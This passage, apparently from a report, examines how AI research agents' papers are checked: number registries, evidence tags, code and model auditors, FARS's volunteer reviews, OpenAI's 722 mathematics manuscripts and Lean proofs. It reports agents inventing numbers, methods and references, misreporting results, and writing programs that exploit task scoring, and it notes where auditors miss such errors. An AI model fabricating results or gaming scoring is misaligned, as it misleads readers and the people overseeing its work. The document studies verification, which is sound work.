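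Park and colleagues then changed the ranking to favour errors that are important and easy to repair. The new ranking left about as many wrong answers unread as the old one, but 102 of the errors it selected had a definite correction in the evidence, compared with 43 before. It selected nearly all the altered numbers but none of the 60 answers that distorted the scope of a finding, so an author who prioritised checks this way would fix many numbers but leave the overclaims in place.

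For the hypothetical paper with 200 claims, the obvious way to save time is to check only a sample of the 60 claims about other people's work. If one in six of these is wrong, as in published medical papers, ten need correcting. A careful check of 15 chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error, which would give the author good reason to check the other 45.

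## Handing part of the checking to software

Software can check every claim in a draft for a few dollars, so an author has little reason to have it check only a sample. But it detects some kinds of error much better than others. Three AI research agents from 2026 have different built-in checks, and their results give a fair idea of which errors an author can leave to software.

### A list of measured values

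*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that takes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The agent checks numbers in four steps.

1. During the experiments, software saves every result in a registry, including the average for each experimental condition and the value from each single run.
2. Software fills the paper's tables from the registry. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it.
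3. When the draft is finished, a program extracts every number from the text and looks for it among the values for the same condition.
4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the program rejects the whole paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that a search through all of an agent's files finds a match for almost any number, so limiting the search to one condition matters. The placeholder also helps because it leaves a gap where other agents would write something plausible.

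To see what verification contributes, the researchers switched it off and had the agent write papers on ten machine-learning topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Five papers scored high enough for acceptance, compared with three when verification was on. But three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced, and the researchers found no such values in the papers written with verification on.

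Checking numbers against a registry doesn't show whether a measurement means anything. One paper compared eight versions of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. The experiment had gone wrong, and all eight versions showed a bias of exactly zero. The zeros were real measurements, so the paper passed the check. In another run on the same topic, a person had asked the system to make sure the versions gave different results, and the comparison worked.

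### Links from claims to evidence

Google's ScientistOne writes and checks a plain account of its research before it writes the paper (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *ScientistOne*). Every factual claim in the account has a tag naming its evidence, such as a line in a log or an entry in the bibliography. Code confirms that the evidence exists and that the reported score matches the recorded one. A language model looks for overclaims, contradictions and missing comparisons, and the system revises the account until the checks find no more problems or revision no longer helps.

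Rewording can introduce new errors, so a program called the Claim Verifier compares every claim in the draft with its evidence. It checks numbers and methods against logs, and citations against the abstracts of the cited papers. The system then rewrites or removes the claims that failed. It also strips the tags from the text, so readers of the finished paper do not see the provenance links.

The software matched 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) in 15 papers to the log line named in their tag. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". But the check allows a difference of 5%, so a reported accuracy of 90% would match a logged 86%, and many machine-learning papers are about smaller differences than that. The writing agent also chooses the tags, so if it copies a number from the wrong experiment and tags that line, the number passes.

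The team also built an audit for finished papers from any agent. It reruns the submitted program to check the reported score, looks for programs that exploit the task's scoring, searches for every reference in several databases, and has language models compare the methods section with the code. The team applied it to 75 papers by five systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Score reproduced | Program broke the task's rules | References not found | Methods matched the code |
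|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The first column leaves out one task because its score depends on the speed of the computer.)

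ScientistOne did best on every check, but the same researchers designed both the system and the audit, which gave the system an advantage. They also had to adapt the other systems to these tasks. They attribute most of the rule-breaking by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 to a poor fit between its design and the tasks. They advise against comparing it with the others on that check or on the match with the code.

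AutoResearchClaw scored low even though it has a number registry. Meng and colleagues traced its failures to missing helper files, an altered scoring program and random variation, not to invented numbers. A registry shows that some run produced a value, but not that the submitted program will produce it again. It also doesn't cover descriptions. The agent that writes AutoResearchClaw's papers receives no information about how the program works, so it made up names and procedures for the methods section.

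In four of the seven failures by AI Scientist-v2, the writing model had taken a score from a side experiment. One paper reported 25.39, a real score from an ablation, when the submitted program had scored 22.79. This is another case of the misattribution that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe.

The three missing references in the AutoResearchClaw papers are the same reference, repeated in three papers. It cites a real paper under an informal title, "SGD with Momentum", taken from a hand-edited list that comes with the software. Most authors would call that a wrong title, not an invented reference.

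ScientistOne's one mismatch was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the program was a fixed routing procedure that never used one. Google's summary for general readers, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote. Unless one of them also used it, the summary attributes a real error to the wrong system.

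The audit can miss things too. One DeepScientist program used the same trick that counted as rule-breaking for AI-Researcher, but it passed because only two of five model judgements flagged it. The Claim Verifier also doesn't fully cover exaggerated wording such as "near-optimal". A reviewer program gave papers from three ScientistOne runs on one task scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10, and Meng and colleagues blame the low scores on such wording.

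### Code for whatever code can decide

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) divides the writing among 30 specialised agents. Each agent passes on its work as a file in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks the file before the next agent can use it. If a check fails, the file goes back with the reason for the failure to the agent that made it.

Their rule is to use code for every check that code can do. For each number the paper may contain, an agent writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw results. Software reruns the recipes whenever an agent edits the text. Code also checks that quotations from abstracts are word for word and that any comparison described as significant has a p-value below 0.05. Language models judge whether a cited paper supports a sentence, whether a claim goes beyond its evidence and whether a figure shows what it is meant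 to show. When a model reports a problem, code checks that the report quotes a sentence that is in the paper.

In five runs, these checks caught 85 errors, which the agents then fixed. The largest group was layout errors, such as figures printed pages away from the text about them, and many others were incomplete forms. Some errors were in the wording, such as when a revision changed "noise rate" to "flip rate" in four sections. The checks also raised eight false alarms. In one, a check flagged a sentence about a non-significant result as a claim of significance.

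The planted-defect test covered the two jobs that depend most on a model's judgement, checking citations and claims. Nguyen and Bagci put five wrong citations and six overclaims into one finished paper. For one overclaim, they took an admission that the method had not been compared with other noise-robust methods and changed it to say that the method outperformed them. The auditing agents found all eleven errors in each of three repetitions. They raised two false alarms in 57 judgements of unaltered claims and none in 18 judgements of unaltered citations. The result is excellent, but eleven errors in one paper is a small test, and Nguyen and Bagci had also built the auditors.

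### The overclaim that survived

Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent. Of 618 numbers, one was wrong, in a paper by the single agent. Claims that went beyond what the study had tested were more common. One ScientistCrew abstract began with "Label noise [wrong labels in the training data] lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression.

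The claim auditor had let this wording through because of ScientistCrew's ledger, which lists the claims that the data support. The system's writers may state only those claims. The auditor linked a sentence about linear classifiers to the ledger's claim about logistic regression and accepted the broader term. When the same auditor checked the paper without the ledger, it flagged the wording. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that such an auditor "inherits the blind spots of the claims".

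They therefore added a list of what the study had not tested. If "linear classifiers" is on the list, code rejects any sentence with that term unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limit or names what the study did test. With these rules, the auditor caught four of the five overclaims that people had found, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable sentences (21 of 173 instead of 24). The code check alone caught two. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing these five sentences, so the gain may not carry over to new papers. A writer can also still overclaim in words that aren't on the list.

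ScientistCrew and the single agent each made three errors on the two studies that both wrote up, although ScientistCrew produced about 90 times as much output. Two papers per system are too few to show which is more accurate, but they suggest that the errors left after this much checking are mostly errors of scope.

### How well models find errors in finished papers

An author whose draft came from an ordinary chatbot has no registry or ledger, and can only give a model the finished text. This worked badly in two 2025 tests. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only about one in 16 of its flags matched a known error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined a paper's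 main claims. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

Scores in 2026 are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

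The jump from 21.1% overstates the progress, because the new test left out figures, where o3 was weakest, and the marking was less strict. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors. Jayaram and colleagues did not count false alarms in this test, but they surveyed authors who had used the tool on their own conference papers. Over 90% found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other thought its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

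In Litvak's test with planted errors, GPT-5.5 caught the most errors (71 of 100), but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other 441 or so may be right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody has checked. The scientists in Kim's study needed 7.3 minutes per criticism. At that rate, judging the 51 or so comments on an average paper would take over six hours.

Dividing up the reading seems to help most with errors that depend on context. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a program that keeps a running summary as it reads found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single model call did. It had almost no advantage on altered mathematical symbols, which a reader can often spot without the rest of the paper. It found 47.3% of those, and the single call found 45.8%.

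### The machine cost of writing and checking

Checking an article by machine costs more than writing it by machine, at least for news. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write misleading news-style articles and an agent check them with web searches. An article cost 1.45 US cents to write and an estimated 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because writing costs differed, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents per article for every model.

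Scientific papers are longer, and much of their evidence is in data files and logs that a web search can't reach, so neither the ratio nor the prices apply to them. Searches also made up almost two thirds of the checking cost, and an author who has the cited papers could avoid most of them. The closest figure for a scientific paper is still the $3.20 for a FactReview report, the kind that cut reviewing time by about three quarters. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents per paper, or about four cents per planted error it caught, while the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors. All of these cost much less than a person's check, which costs $280 to $900.

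### Traceable claims and shared mistakes

Some researchers want machine checks to become a condition of publishing. One is King, who helped build Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own yeast experiments. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that every factual statement in a machine-written paper should be traceable to a publication, data, an experiment, an analysis or a proof. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a writing system with human approval, likewise says that a claim without traceable support should fail. Its designers have defined what the record of support should contain but have not yet built the software to check it.

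There is a strong case for having an agent record where each number came from as it writes. This takes almost no extra work, while reconstructing the source afterwards is slow and sometimes impossible. The record also lets a sceptical reader check one claim without repeating the study. But the paper with eight zeros shows that traceability is only a minimum standard, since all its numbers were traceable.

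The main objection is that, for claims code can't decide, one language model has to judge what another wrote and may share its mistakes. Litvak's results partly support this. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different models' results raised the total found from 71 to 91, and adding the two commercial services raised it to 93. Different models therefore miss different errors, so an author should have a draft checked by a model from a different company than the one that wrote it.

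To create one of the seven omissions that every system missed, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure. A careful human reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results.

A different model can also be more lenient. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model judge 30 of the submissions from *Into the Unknown* using the same instructions, and it passed twice as many as the official judge did. The two judges mostly agreed on which companies' agents did better, so model judges may be good enough to compare systems. But a pass from one of them is weak evidence of any particular paper's quality.

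### What is left for a person

| Software can settle | A person still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Whether the cited work exists | Whether it supports the sentence |
| Whether a number follows from the results file | Whether the experiment measured the right thing |
| Whether a quotation matches its source word for word | Whether the missing context changes its meaning |
| Whether a p-value is below 0.05 | Whether the difference is large enough to matter |
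| Whether a formal proof is valid, using a checker such as Lean | Whether the theorem is the one the text describes |

Models can help with the right-hand column, and the planted-defect test suggests they are getting good at it. But their verdicts there are opinions, which an author can't check by rerunning them like a calculation. ScientistCrew's final report helps by listing what its checks could not settle, including weak claims and citations that the auditor couldn't verify from an abstract.

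The checks that software does most reliably are also the quickest for a person. In the estimate for a paper with 200 claims, a full check took 9.3 hours with the evidence ready. If code could settle all 120 claims about the team's own methods and results, which is optimistic, it would save two hours, at a minute per claim. A person would still need 7.3 hours to check the interpretations and the claims about other people's work.

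Provenance links could save much more. The same check took 30 hours when the author had to find the evidence, and links straight to the right passage or log line would save up to 20 of those hours, even if a person still made every judgement.

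## When manuscripts arrive by the hundred: FARS and OpenAI's mathematics papers

After software has checked everything it can, a person still needs about seven hours to check the rest of a paper with 200 claims. An author with one draft can find that time. But in 2026 two AI developers released papers by the hundred, and it was unclear who would check them all.

### 166 papers in 417 hours

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is an AI agent that does research on AI. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe its first public run in *FARS*. They suggested nine topics, such as continual learning, and let the system choose its own questions. Some of its agents propose a hypothesis, others plan and run the experiments, and a last group writes the paper. The run took 417 hours and produced 166 short papers for about $186,000, or one paper every two and a half hours at about $1,120 each.

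FARS has many of the same safeguards as other recent agents. Before drafting starts, one agent links each central claim to the experiments and files behind it. Later steps compare the numbers with those files, check the references and look for overstated claims. Tang and colleagues published all the papers, including the weak ones, together with the code, logs and raw outputs.

They then advertised for volunteer reviewers. They chose 88 of the 583 applicants, and 55 of the 88 delivered at least one review. In just over three weeks, these 55 wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. Nobody reviewed the other 26. The reviewers had to compare each paper's claims with its files.

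Tang and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took. Students in the FactReview experiment needed 95.6 minutes per paper without a machine report. At that rate, 282 reviews would take about 450 hours, slightly more than FARS needed to do the research and write the papers. The papers are shorter than usual, which saves time, but reading code and logs adds time.

### What the reviewers found in the files

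The reviewers reported an integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (27.9% of those reviewed). The instructions reserved this label for deception or a conflict between a paper and its files. Of the 282 reviews, 124 describe at least one of the problems below, often as an ordinary weakness.

| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that also report a violation |
|---|---|---|
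| Biased experiments, such as unfair comparisons or unreported bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or poorly reasoned writing | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that conflict with the logs or can't be traced | 21 | 16 |
| Invented references and unsupported citations | 16 | 13 |
| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
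| False or exaggerated novelty | 5 | 1 |

(A language model sorted the reviewers' comments into these groups, so the counts are approximate.)

Tang and colleagues conclude that reviewers "reliably caught" the gravest problems, such as untraceable numbers. Their figures don't show this. Reviewers who mentioned a method that didn't match the code nearly always reported a violation, but nobody knows how many mismatches they overlooked, and there are signs that they overlooked some. With 47 reports for 39 papers, at least 31 papers have exactly one report. A few of these probably had only one reviewer. But if violations were as common among the 45 papers with a single review as among the rest, more than 20 of the 31 had at least one other reviewer who had access to the same files and reported no violation. In each of those cases, either one reviewer was too strict or another missed something.

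Reviewers reported a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper 0 out of 10, and in 2.0% of those that gave it a 6, the threshold for acceptance. But the same person gave the score and looked for violations, and someone who finds invented results will naturally give a low score, so these rates don't show that the better papers are safe.

Few papers scored well. Of the 95 with more than one review, two averaged 6. A reviewer program that saw only the papers gave them an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people.

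Tang and colleagues submitted three of the papers to arXiv after a brief human check of facts, citations and files. They left the results unchanged. A reviewer had raised concerns about the integrity of one paper's files, and the researchers do not explain how they resolved those concerns.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

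The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, 14 more manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. These numbers are small, but they include only problems found in the first few days.

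Many of the manuscripts came with a proof that a computer can check. It is unclear who, if anyone, checked the others. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the results, but its announcement mentions no referees. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that a note in the repository warns that results without a computer-checkable proof may contain errors. In practice, the company left the checking to whoever wanted to use a result. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, likewise concludes that the work of checking falls to everyone else.

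### How Lean checks a proof

The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In symbols, if m = 2a and n = 2b, then there is a whole number c such that m + n = 2c. The proof has to supply c, and a + b works because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If the proof gives a − b instead, Lean's kernel rejects it. A finished Lean proof therefore can't contain a sign error of this kind, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code.

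A reader who trusts the kernel does not need to read the proof. The kernel is a program and has had a bug that could let it accept a false proof, but an independent program can recheck the proof's code.

Until recently, few mathematicians had time to translate a proof into Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate one 166-page proof by OpenAI. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 800 hours, 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, OpenAI was still almost 800 times as fast as people would be.

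### What a person still has to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. A careless translation replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which include 0 in Lean. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, although nobody could prove it.

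A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only the case n = 3, Lean would accept a proof of it, and a reader who saw only that the code passed might believe the whole theorem had been proved.

Manuscript 194 in OpenAI's release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never presented the code as covering more than that. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result.

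This lowers the share of manuscripts that a computer has fully checked. Xena estimates that about 45% came with some Lean code, and Signal Desk reports 300 formalised main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. Subtracting the 38 from Xena's 290 leaves about 250, or roughly 35%.

Someone also has to check that the statements match the papers. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this, according to Leech and colleagues. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers had still not been tested this way, though there was no reason to expect them to fail.

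For a mathematician who knows Lean, comparing a statement with its paper is usually easy, but it becomes hard when the statement depends on long definitions that are not in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

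Running the code can itself be difficult. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer could not handle the 13 million lines, so the company had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A more recent case shows why the exact statement matters. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, so the Lean check doesn't cover everything in them.

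### Assumptions for people, deductions for software

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes using Lean in other sciences. An agent turns a question into a mathematical model, lists the assumptions it needs, and proves its answer from them in Lean. Once the kernel accepts the proof, a scientist sees only the assumptions and the conclusions. If the scientist rejects any of them, the agent has to revise its work.

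One of their test questions concerns a box of 50 balls from which someone has drawn ten, all black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black, which depends partly on whether each ball goes back into the box. Using the beta family of distributions, a common choice, the probability is about 84% if the balls go back and 82% if they stay out. Lean would accept a correct proof of either figure, so a person has to decide which assumptions fit the real box.

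The other questions were about estimating the number of fish in a lake, when to add salt to heating water, and how fast a cup of coffee cools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each answered all four correctly. In the eight final proofs, people had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines, or about 13%. The time saved was smaller than the reduction in reading, because the scientists often sent the work back. The eight proofs took 27 rounds of review, including six for one answer about the fish.

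This is a good way to check deductions, but most of the errors in the cases so far would enter such a system as assumptions. If Jr. AI Scientist had written its LoCoOp paper this way, "the experiment used three random seeds" would have been a premise, and Lean would have checked the calculations based on it without detecting that the three runs never happened. In the estimate for a paper with 200 claims, the 60 claims about other people's work and the 70 about the team's own methods would also be premises, and someone would still have to check all 130 against their sources.

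Medvedev and colleagues suggest building databases of assumptions that experts have certified. That would help with physical constants and standard models, which many studies share, but not with what a team did on a particular day. Scientists would also have to learn to read Lean. Otherwise, they could approve a premise that doesn't mean what they think it does.

### More papers than anyone can check

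Medvedev and colleagues argue that the cost of rechecking results, not the ability to produce them, is now what limits AI-assisted research. The arithmetic behind this is short. Let B be the hours that all the available checkers have in a month, and τ the hours that one text takes. The checkers can get through B/τ texts, no matter how many exist. If N texts appear that month and N is larger than B/τ, the share that anyone checks is

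> B / (τ × N)

If the 55 FARS reviewers each gave ten hours a month, B would be 550 hours. With the evidence ready, a paper with 200 claims takes 9.3 hours to check, so they could check 59 papers a month. FARS, running without a break, would write about 287 papers in 30 days, so the reviewers could check 21% of them. If Tang and colleagues ran a second copy of FARS, those 59 papers would be only 10% of the output. If the reviewers had to find the evidence themselves, each paper would take 30 hours and they could check only 18 a month. The FARS papers are short and may take less time to check, but the share checked would still halve each time the output doubled.

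Finding people to check the papers seems to be harder than paying them, since 26 papers have no review. At $30 an hour, a full check costs $280 to $900, less than the $1,120 that FARS spent on producing a paper. Checkers could read a sample of the claims in every paper, but a small sample can easily miss the few errors in a fairly good paper. Better models would make the unchecked papers less risky, but people would not check any more of them.

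The argument depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that B stays fixed as N grows. This is roughly true of volunteers but not of authors, since each paper with a human author adds someone who can check it. The second is that every paper is worth checking, but a wrong paper that nobody reads or cites does little harm. The argument therefore applies best to work like OpenAI's, where a few people release many results that others will want to build on.

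### Four ways to respond

If authors were responsible for the checking, B could grow with N. Authors also have the files and know what they did. This has become realistic for individual mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for verifying a paper in Lean that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. OpenAI accepts the principle that authors are responsible. A spokesperson said of an earlier release, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results" (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

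A company can accept responsibility for 722 manuscripts without anyone having read them. arXiv's ban applies only to authors who leave obvious traces, and it doesn't cover GitHub, where OpenAI published. To have much effect, a rule would need to require something outsiders can see, such as a Lean proof of the main theorem or the name of a person who checked each manuscript.

Another response is to count a generated paper as raw material, like an entry in a database, and not as a publication until someone has checked it. Scientists would then need to check only the results they wanted to use. arXiv has moved in this direction. Its computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Mathematicians could require a formal proof in a shared library.

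Avasthi (2026) objects that with rules like arXiv's, even the strongest supporters of open science are accidentally building journals. Such rules also move the queue to peer reviewers, who have no more time than arXiv's moderators. Formal libraries also carry risk. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that a badly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

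Recording what nobody has checked takes much less work than checking it. When OpenAI released ten earlier results, it included a file that lists the twelve main theorems, where to find each one in the code and which axioms it uses. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader who wants to check the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so nobody should mistake the review for human peer review.

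A label like this is not a check, though, and it is easily lost. Someone who cites a theorem rarely mentions its review status, and the next author may not look it up. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of a construction they shared with the third, which shows how an error can spread this way. A record would work better if software followed the citations and warned every later paper's authors when a result failed.

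arXiv has chosen to limit volume with its cap of two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, and a cap is the only one of the four responses that could reduce such a load quickly. It did not do so in its first month, when submissions reached a new record, according to Times Higher Education.

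Avasthi makes the best case against the cap, which is that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much people produce. Someone whose software runs careful analyses overnight may have more than two good papers a month, and rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The cap also doesn't limit large releases elsewhere. At two a month, one person would have needed 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to arXiv, but the company could post them all on GitHub in a day.
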